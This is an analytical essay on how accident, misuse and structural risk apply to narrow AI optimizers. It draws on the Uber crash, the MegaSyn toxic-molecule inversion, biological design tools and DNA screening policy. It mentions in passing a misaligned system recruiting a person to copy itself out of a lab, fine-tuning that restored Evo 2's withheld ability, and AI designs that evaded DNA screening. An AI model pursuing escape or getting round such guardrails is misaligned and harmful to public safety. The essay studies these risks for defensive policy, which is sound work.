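# Accident, misuse and structural risk in narrow AI tools

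## What accident, misuse and structural risk mean, and what a narrow optimizer is

Researchers often sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into three groups. Accident risk is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Misuse risk is harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and the interaction of many parties, and that no one party could have prevented by acting differently. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) proposed structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they thought the other two groups left out a good deal.

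Discussions of accident, misuse and structural risk usually concern machines that act in the world, such as cars and weapons, or the general-purpose systems that AI companies are trying to build. A lot of the AI in use is neither. It proposes molecules, suggests prices or ranks patients by risk, in one domain and by one fixed score. Such a system is a narrow optimizer. It is also non-agentic, meaning that it has no aims about the world and takes no action to bring anything about. It returns an output, and a person or another program acts on it. The three categories are hard to apply to narrow optimizers because they rely on words like "intend" and "misbehave", and any intent behind a harm involving a narrow optimizer comes from outside the system.

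### How a narrow optimizer works

Route planning is a harmless example. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to show what he meant by a tool. As he understood the software, it considers several possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the one with the best score. A user who dislikes the result can change some settings and look at another.

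This example has all the parts of a narrow optimizer. The routes are the set of candidates X. A score s assigns a number s(x) to each candidate x. A procedure looks for the candidate with the highest score, written x* = argmax s(x). The output is either x* alone or the top few candidates in order.

Suppose that three routes across a town take 24, 27 and 31 minutes, and that the score is the travel time, with less being better. The program returns the 24-minute route, even if that route passes a primary school just as the children come out, because the score includes nothing about schools. Now suppose that someone adds a five-minute penalty for passing the school. The first route counts as 29 minutes, and the program returns the 27-minute one. The penalty changes the target, which is the quantity that the optimizer has to raise, lower or predict, but the search procedure stays the same.

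The target-setter is whoever chooses the target and decides what to do with the output. With a route planner, the company and the driver share this role, since the company picks the factors and the driver picks the destination and can ignore the advice. Travel time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters, presumably something like a good journey. A proxy can work well for years and still fail to match the real aim on a particular street.

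Narrow optimizers differ in how they search through their candidates. A program choosing among a few thousand patients or apartments can score every one and sort the list. There are too many possible molecules to score them all, so a design program typically proposes some, scores them, alters the promising ones and repeats. The result scores well but is not necessarily the best. More computing power helps the program find higher-scoring candidates but does not improve the proxy used to score them.

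The score may be a formula that someone wrote, or it may come from a trained model. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a set of recorded examples as closely as possible. With a trained model, people choose the target earlier and less visibly, when they decide what the recorded examples should measure. A model that only predicts is still a narrow optimizer in this sense, because somebody uses its predictions to rank things.

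### Tools and agents

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that its staff neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He described each as a short set of instructions. A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D, and then summarises the calculation for the user, covering what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions also score well on P. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes A.

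The calculation is the same in both, so whether a program is a tool depends on what follows the search, not on how clever the search is. Karnofsky argued that programmers can keep the two steps apart in most or all modern software, and that describing a tool as "wanting" something is "a category error". A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deliberately deceive anyone.

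Karnofsky was mainly writing about how a future general AI should work, and one reply addressed that case. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* imagines a superintelligent tool whose top plan, with steps such as funding a laboratory, sending an email and typing a sequence of commands, is far too complicated for a person to judge. The person would depend entirely on the tool's summary, so the rules for writing a good summary would matter as much as an agent's goals do. Commenters objected that Karnofsky had a weaker and more transparent kind of system in mind. They seem to be right about narrow optimizers, since a route or a price leaves little room for manipulating the user. But a smaller version of Armstrong's point still applies, because the person who acts on an output can weigh only what the screen shows. If it shows just a recommendation and a score, "human review" may amount to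 reading the score.

The distinction has a second weakness, which matters more for narrow tools. Anyone can add the missing "execute" step afterwards. If a shop sends a pricing program's output straight to its shelf labels, the combined system computes A and then does A, even though the optimizer is unchanged. The same is true if a manager approves every recommendation without looking. It therefore helps to have a name for the target-setter and the optimizer considered as one system, such as "human-tool pair".

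### The last step in the chain

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe, then at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote their article, analysts mostly divided AI risks into two groups, misuse and accident. In the article, misuse covers the possibility that people use AI "in an unethical manner". The clearest cases involve malicious motives, but the definition leaves some room for people who are merely callous. The examples are deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) used for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs. Accidents are harms from "AI systems behaving in unintended ways", such as a collision after a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings.

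They complained that both groups direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Governments therefore write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culpable individuals, though the chain is often much longer and offers other places to intervene. The article's example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, the railways helped to bring the war about because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them.

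Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added two questions. The first is how AI affects structure, meaning the environment in which people make decisions and the incentives they face, and whether it could push even competent and well-meaning decision-makers into damaging or risky choices. They suggest that it might do so by making nuclear deterrence less stable, by favouring attack over defence in computer networks, or by giving large firms an advantage that ends in monopoly. The second is how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI. Harm that arises from these incentives may look at first like a simple accident or misuse.

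They also gave a test for sorting cases, which is the most useful part of the article. People who think in terms of misuse want to change a malicious individual's motives or access, while those who think in terms of accidents want a more patient, competent or careful engineer. Both pick out a single agent whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. A risk is structural when no single agent could change it much by behaving differently. The article compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, gave them an example. He thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed, and a cautious general on one side would not remove that pressure.

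Little of this is specific to AI. Safety science, the study of how industrial and transport disasters happen, has made a similar move. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how the field went beyond the "Swiss cheese model", which treats failures as random, to the view that risk depends on how a system is put together. On that view, the best defence is a design that leaves the hazard out. The paper argues that AI developers pay too little attention to design at this level.

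### Uber's crash in Tempe

The article's main example of an accident with structural causes is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed her as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. (The car steered and braked for itself, so it was not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It is here for what it reveals about the categories.)

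Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

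That was in February 2019. Nine months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which complicates the story. According to the report, the car's radar did detect Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than the design permitted. It waited one second, a delay Uber had built in because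 it worried about false alarms, and then began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

So the commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right, and the claim about the brake largely holds up too. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active and with ideal sensors, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. But Uber and Volvo told investigators that the braking was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

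Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* (November 2018) cited employees and internal documents in reporting that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. Khosrowshahi and another Uber executive played down the report to staff and implied that it was not factual. Business Insider replied that it had talked to half a dozen people who were all Uber employees on the day of the crash. Pressure from above is a plausible motive, but the claim rests on anonymous sources.

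The NTSB independently reached a broader diagnosis. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It faulted Arizona's oversight of testing as well. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, used nearly the same image as Zwetsloot and Dafoe when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

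Whether the Tempe crash passes their test for a structural risk depends on what counts as one agent. If the agent is a single engineer, the crash may pass, because a more cautious engineer would have faced the same deadline and the same boss, and might well have given way. If the agent is Uber as a whole, it fails, because the company could have kept the Volvo brake working. Uber did so after the crash, and the NTSB credits the change with reducing the risk. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash as well. The crash therefore had structural causes, but one party could have prevented it. The same ambiguity will arise wherever the target-setter is a firm with many employees.

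### A perspective more than a category

Confusion of this kind prompted a follow-up, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, in which Jess Whittlestone and a co-author drew on a talk by Zwetsloot. They argued that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk, and that there is no fixed list of structural risks. Looking at a risk this way means asking which incentives made harmful actions more likely, even for competent people who meant well. The same question applies to accidents and misuse. The post describes the Uber crash both as a risk with structural causes and as partly an accident, although one reader objected to calling a deliberate trade of safety for appearances an accident.

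If this is right, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It is better to ask how much the incentives contributed to a given risk, and how much changing them would help compared with other measures. Whittlestone and the co-author do allow that some risks arise mostly from structure, without malice or incompetence, and that people may reserve the name "structural risk" for those if they admit that the border is vague. When sorting cases, it seems best to keep both uses but separate them. Almost any case can have structural causes, but calling it a structural risk in the strict sense requires the harder finding that no one party could have prevented the harm by acting differently.

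### Google DeepMind's four areas

By 2025 Dafoe was at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a longer scheme. The paper is mainly about severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it states that its areas of risk apply to harms from AI in general. The scheme is still current: Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call the paper the best place to read their team's overall vision.

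| Area | Definition | Key driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be incorrect |
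| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know that they would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend | The real world is complex | A system that runs a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

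The last row keeps the 2019 test almost unchanged, and the paper adds a distinction about timing. Mistakes happen so quickly that the surrounding society hardly changes, whereas structural harms build up slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them. The paper also splits the old accident group into misalignment and mistakes, depending on what the AI system knew. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction but keeps the word "accidents" for cases where nobody realises the consequences, and uses "misalignment" for an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent. Google DeepMind (2025) itself wrote "accidents" instead of "mistakes" when it announced its own paper.

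The definition of misuse has also narrowed. In 2019 unethical use counted as misuse, but now the user must also intend the harm and act against the developer's wishes.

Shah and colleagues say that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They group pathways to harm by the kind of remedy each calls for, and they expect many real cases to be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory.

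### What a tool can know

The word "knowingly" in the short definition of misalignment excludes narrow optimizers. A route planner contains distances and traffic speeds, but nothing about harm or about its developer's wishes beyond the score. It doesn't know, in the ordinary sense, what its output will do to anyone, so it cannot be misaligned under this definition. Harm that follows from its output must be misuse, a mistake or structural, or else something the scheme doesn't name.

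Shah and colleagues use "misaligned" in a slightly different sense from the ordinary one. In the body of the paper, they count an AI system's behaviour as misaligned when it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and so one that is present in the system or its training process. Flawed training data and a badly chosen reward both qualify. Their first example is a very narrow tool, decision software that disproportionately rejects loan applicants from minority groups. Harm that happens for reasons outside the system counts as a mistake instead, as when an AI system jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral.

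A narrow tool can be misaligned by DeepMind's fuller definition if the fault lies in its data, its score or its workings and the designers would disown that fault. This condition excludes an important kind of case. Suppose a firm builds an optimizer for its own use, picks a target, expects that pursuing it will hurt people, and gets exactly the output it asked for. The tool is not misaligned, because the designers endorse the reasons for that output. Misuse requires a user who defies the developer, and here they are the same firm. The firm might argue that the harm was strictly unintended because it foresaw the harm but did not seek it. Still, it would be strange to call the result a mistake when the people in charge expected it. And if the firm could simply have picked another target, the harm is not structural either.

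The tool can also be considered together with the firm that uses it. The firm supplies an aim and some knowledge of the consequences, and the optimizer supplies the search. Misalignment in this broader sense is a mismatch between what an agent, here the firm and the optimizer together, pursues and what it should pursue. Anyone who claims misalignment always has to specify whose aims are being compared with whose. A loan model might be compared with the bank that uses it, but the bank and the model together would have to be compared with someone else, such as the applicants or the public.

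Examining the tool alone cannot be enough to tell whether a person and a tool are misaligned as a pair, since the same route planner serves an ambulance and a getaway car. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, hold that examining a model is enough to assess its own misalignment, at least for specific inputs. It is also unclear how closely a person and a tool must be joined before they count as one agent. A driver who ignores Google Maps' suggested route half the time has surely not formed a new agent with it, but a firm that acts on every one of a tool's outputs without reading them perhaps has.

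## A drug-design model turned towards toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited to speak at a conference about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds the conference every two years to discuss research that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, had never considered how their work could be misused, so they tested the idea on their own software.

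That software, MegaSyn, is a narrow optimizer. It proposes molecules, and trained models predict how strongly each one will have the wanted biological effect and how toxic it will be. Normally the predicted effect raises a molecule's score and the predicted toxicity lowers it. For the conference, Urbina and Ekins made predicted toxicity raise the score too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two molecules each get 7 points for the wanted effect, and that the first gets 1 point for toxicity and the second gets 6. With these same predictions, the first molecule scores higher, by 6 to 1, if the program subtracts toxicity, and the second scores higher, by 13 to 8, if the program adds it.

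In under six hours on an ordinary computer, the program listed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, although none of these were in the training data. Many others were new molecules that the models predicted would be more toxic than publicly known agents. Urbina was unsettled by how routine the work felt, telling Scientific American that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before."

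The whole exercise took place on a computer, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules or checked whether a chemist could make them. The list included known weapons, which shows that the search could find lethal substances. The evidence about the new molecules is weaker, because they were unlike the compounds used to train the toxicity model, and a model's predictions are generally less reliable for molecules so different from its training examples. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that the program produced over 40,000 "toxins", since these were predictions, only some of which are known to be correct.

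Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and did nothing more to narrow down the results. They described the exercise in a 2022 commentary with Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. According to Ekins's later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details after the authors had censored themselves. The White House asked for a briefing and the FBI telephoned. Ekins lists this attention in the slides and then asks whether the work should have been done at all.

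### Whether the exercise was misuse

A poison from a drug-design program looks like the clearest case of misuse among the harms a narrow optimizer might cause. The program searched correctly for what the score rewarded, so there was no accident to prevent or bug to fix. A more accurate toxicity model would make the company's ordinary work safer, but it would also have made this exercise more dangerous. In *A different shade of grey*, a critical response to the commentary, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees, writing that anyone who has worked in computational drug design knows that a program built to lower toxicity can be inverted to raise it.

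The exercise itself was not misuse under the usual definitions. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and Urbina and Ekins intended a warning. Google DeepMind's definition also fails to fit, both for that reason and because it specifies use "against the intent of the developer", and here the users were the developers. The question is more debatable under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's older wording, which covers any unethical use, because the team admitted to having crossed "a grey moral boundary". Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they had stopped in the right place.

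Still, people classify the exercise as misuse. OECD's *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, says it highlights a significant risk of misuse. That is fair as a claim about risk, since Urbina and Ekins showed that someone could misuse a drug-design program but did not do so themselves.

A hostile user would change the classification without changing anything in the software.

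| Who changes the target | Means harm? | Defies the developer? | Misuse for Anderljung and Hazell? | Misuse for Shah and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own scientists, as a warning | No | No | No | No |
| A customer or intruder who wants a weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weapons programme that builds its own generator | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last row doesn't fit DeepMind's scheme well. A government that wants new weapons would probably build its own generator or adapt free software, so it wouldn't be going against any developer's intent, except perhaps that of whoever wrote the free software. The narrower definition makes sense for an AI laboratory deciding how to protect its models from misuse by customers, but less sense as a general account of who might do harm with a narrow tool.

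The set of possible molecules, the search and even the reversed score could be the same in all three rows, which differ only in who sets the target. Misuse of a narrow optimizer means that someone who wants the harm has changed its target.

### What the misuse label recommends

The ten recommendations in Ekins's slides include ways to change motives and to limit access, the two remedies that Zwetsloot and Dafoe associated with misuse. To change motives, he wants more ethics training for computing students and wider use of the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a code of conduct for chemists. These measures would mostly reach people like Ekins and Urbina, who had no wish to poison anyone. They might usefully persuade such people to restrict access to their models, but they would do little to deter someone who wants a weapon.

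The proposals on access are more concrete. A company could make users join a waiting list while it checks their credentials. It could also keep the model on its own servers and let people use it only through an application programming interface (API), which takes requests and returns results. Ekins told Scientific American that the API could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limit how many a user may generate. Anderljung and Hazell also propose a log of each user's requests, so that the police could trace an attacker, and an approval process for researchers who need toxic results to develop countermeasures.

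A filter of this kind has to predict toxicity, so it relies on the same sort of model that Urbina and Ekins inverted. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), likewise classes software that predicts biological hazards as a defensive tool that a user could easily invert. Publishing a safety model may therefore reveal part of what it is meant to protect.

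Restrictions also get in the way of medicine. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to estimate it as the product of two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of proper uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

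If the product is above one, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the good it blocks. In an invented example, a tool has 10,000 proper uses for every misuse, and a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a proper use does good, so the value ratio is 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of misuses and wrongly stops 1% of proper uses has a targetedness ratio of 90. The product is 9, so the filter is well worth having. A licensing rule that keeps out 90% of misusers but also drives away 30% of honest users has a targetedness ratio of 3. The product is 0.3, so the rule does more harm than good.

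Nobody has good estimates for this kind of misuse, least of all for how many people would attempt it. Anderljung and Hazell still think some limits on access are justified, because the harm could be severe and an attack would be hard to counter once it had begun. They add that controls outside AI, such as custom chemical manufacturers screening their orders, probably matter more. One reason to agree is that an API protects a model only while its owner keeps the model in house.

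### Biological design tools

Jonas Sandbrink, then at the University of Oxford, coined the term "biological design tools" for systems that learn from biological data and can help to design proteins or other biological agents. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), he distinguished them from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He expected language models to make misuse easier by explaining existing knowledge to more people. Design tools would increase the maximum possible harm, because they would let already skilled people make something worse than nature had produced. Combining the two would be worst, since it might enable many more people to cause that greater harm. He called most of these risks speculative, and the tools of 2023 could design only proteins with fairly simple, single functions.

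His distinction has since become harder to draw, because general-purpose models can now design some proteins themselves and operate the specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites evaluations in which AI agents chose and ran several biological tools, and warns that this may reduce the expertise a user needs. The design tool is still a narrow optimizer, but the agent does part of the work of the person who used to run it.

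The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched for AI-enabled biological tools and published a Global Risk Index. According to Chan and colleagues, the index covers 1,107 tools from 76 countries, and developers released almost as many of them in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. (Zakaria's 2026 slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, give an earlier count of 1,131.) The two organisations picked 57 of the most advanced tools for closer study. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of these "Red", the level of greatest concern, and another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up.

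The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, repeats two of the index's percentages. About 23% of the top tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, meaning that anyone could download and alter them. The second figure is based on only 13 tools, eight of which were open source, so it is a weak estimate for the field. A separate survey in the same report is more informative. It found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards.

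Safeguards for a design tool also differ from those for a chatbot. A chatbot's developer can train it to decline dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for models of proteins and genomes, which process biological sequences and have no representation of what the user intends. A researcher designing a vaccine and an attacker might enter much the same input.

NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* calls the remaining options built-in guardrails and managed access. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security.) The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, tried a built-in guardrail by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Another group later trained the model further and restored the missing ability to a modest degree. Google DeepMind chose managed access for AlphaProteo,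 its protein-design system, and offers it only to selected researchers. This gives the company more control but keeps most biologists out.

### Open release as a structural cause

If someone used an open design tool to make a weapon, the attack would be misuse. But the tool's availability would have more to do with how scientists publish than with anything the attacker did.

A laboratory that releases its code and trained model presumably gains users, citations and credibility, and other researchers can check its results and build on them. If it withholds the model, it loses most of these benefits, while the extra safety goes to the public. Withholding the model may not add much safety. Zakaria notes that many design tools need only modest computing power and open data, so somebody else could well release a similar one. Once the model is released, the laboratory can't recall copies from other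 people's machines.

The evidence fits this picture, although nobody seems to have measured the incentives directly. The Global Risk Index found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how easy it was to get. If developers were weighing the danger before releasing their tools, the more dangerous ones ought to be harder to get. Chan and colleagues conclude that developers often make release decisions by default.

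Two papers from 2026 illustrate how the question can be missed. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* and *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* both include a standard checklist with an item on safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Both papers answer "not applicable", saying that they release no such model. The second paper does say that any released code will come with a warning that its designs need expert review and biosafety screening before an experiment. Two papers are too few to show how common this is, and both answers may be correct under the checklist's terms. But the checklist item covers only what a paper releases, so a paper can present a better method for searching with existing tools without discussing what else people might search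 for.

Whether this makes the problem structural in the strict sense depends on the tool. If one laboratory withheld an ordinary protein-design program, an attacker could download another, so the general availability of such programs passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. But the developer of a tool well ahead of its rivals could make a real difference by withholding it, at least for a few years. Some of the 13 "Red" tools may be that far ahead.

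Rules for general-purpose AI don't help much here. Several governments have considered or adopted reporting requirements for models trained with a very large amount of computation, on the theory that computation predicts capability. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* expresses doubt that this theory holds for biological tools, so such a threshold might miss the dangerous ones. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools continuously and a calculator to help developers assess the risk of their own. Both would encourage risk assessment by people who now skip it, but neither changes what a laboratory gains by releasing its work.

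### How much a design adds

The drug-design exercise may matter less than it seems if, as von Csefalvay argues, designing a weapon was never the hard part. He rates the likelihood that an AI-generated chemical agent will ever be more than a theoretical threat as "very, very low". A toxicity score doesn't show whether anyone could make the substance at a reasonable cost, and a weapon needs other properties besides toxicity. There is also little demand for new agents, since the old ones are deadly enough. He fears that alarm about AI will lead to rules that obstruct research and stop nobody, because a determined state could ignore them.

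Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She considered regulation premature without better evidence. Several virologists expressed similar doubts in *Virologist Opinions*, a set of interviews. They asked why AI should be better than nature at making pathogens worse, or why someone with bad intentions would bother with AI when deadly options already exist in biology.

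Elana Fertig, a computational scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, replied in the same *Scientific American* article that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up making a weapon, even if the later steps remain difficult. Another reply, based on Sandbrink's argument, is that the risk should be judged by extreme cases rather than average ones. He conceded that an attack with a designed pathogen would be improbable, because few people have the motive and the work takes skill, time and money. But a pathogen can spread on its own, and one much worse than any in nature could do so much damage that even a small probability matters.

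Experiments on the practical barriers partly support both sides, though most of them tested language models rather than design tools. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it helped them get somewhat further through the steps. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. So AI seems to help far more with planning and analysis than with laboratory work. A later analysis disputes how reassuring the trial is and argues that researchers have exaggerated the importance of unwritten laboratory skill. The models in the trial are also well over a year old.

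Researchers have used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and confirmed.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument in the chemical case, because the exercise found a quick way to generate designs for toxic molecules, which were not in short supply. The biological case is more worrying because the worst possible harm could increase and general-purpose AI may be weakening the barriers that the sceptics rely on. If those barriers provide most of the protection, it makes sense to maintain them.

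### Screening DNA orders

Turning a digital design into a living thing normally requires synthetic DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialised companies. These suppliers can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because this safeguard is separate from the design tool, it works the same way whether the tool is open or closed, and whether or not its developer considered misuse. Sandbrink called for mandatory screening in 2023 for this reason.

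American policy on screening DNA orders has changed several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal research funding. Another order revoked this in mid-2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, which Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the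 lab, and requires new ones to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wondered whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only within the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. She considers screening necessary but one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

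Design tools also make DNA screening somewhat harder. Suppliers have mostly looked for similarity to known hazards, but a design tool can propose a protein that does a similar job with an unfamiliar sequence. Microsoft researchers showed that existing screening software missed some AI-generated designs. They disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software did substantially better, though Chan and colleagues expect that screeners will have to keep improving as the tools do. Google DeepMind has introduced SynthID Bio, an experimental watermark for AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship. A watermark only helps if the tool's developer adds it and the user leaves it in, and an attacker with an open tool has no reason to leave it in.

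The larger gap is economic. Privately funded laboratories and individuals fall outside the new policy, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI reports that the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. The remedy for one structural problem therefore faces another, because a careful supplier loses business to careless ones, and its screening does little good if an attacker buys from another supplier.

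A legislature, though, can set rules for every supplier in this market, which no single firm can do. Severance and Jordan want Congress to merge two pending bills into one such law, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed rules for the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), from researchers and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American requirements could spread screening well beyond the United States without a treaty, because suppliers abroad want American customers. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers of synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

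Screening DNA orders would not catch the molecules on Urbina and Ekins's list, which contain no DNA and would come from chemical suppliers. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts many of the ingredients for known weapons, but a new molecule might not need them. The nearest equivalent to DNA screening is Anderljung and Hazell's proposal that companies screen orders for chemicals.

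## Two health-care predictors, one that mistook cost for need and one accused of cutting care short

A drug-design program becomes dangerous when someone who wants poison reverses its target. Two predictors in American health care are harder to classify because the people who set their targets had ordinary business reasons for their choices. One selected patients for extra care, and researchers have explained in detail how it disadvantaged Black patients. The other estimates how long a patient needs care after a hospital stay. A lawsuit accuses the company behind it of using the estimates to cut that care short, but no court has yet decided whether it did.

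### A score for choosing patients

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest and most typical examples. The paper did not name the product, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as ImpactPro, from Optum, a part of UnitedHealth Group.

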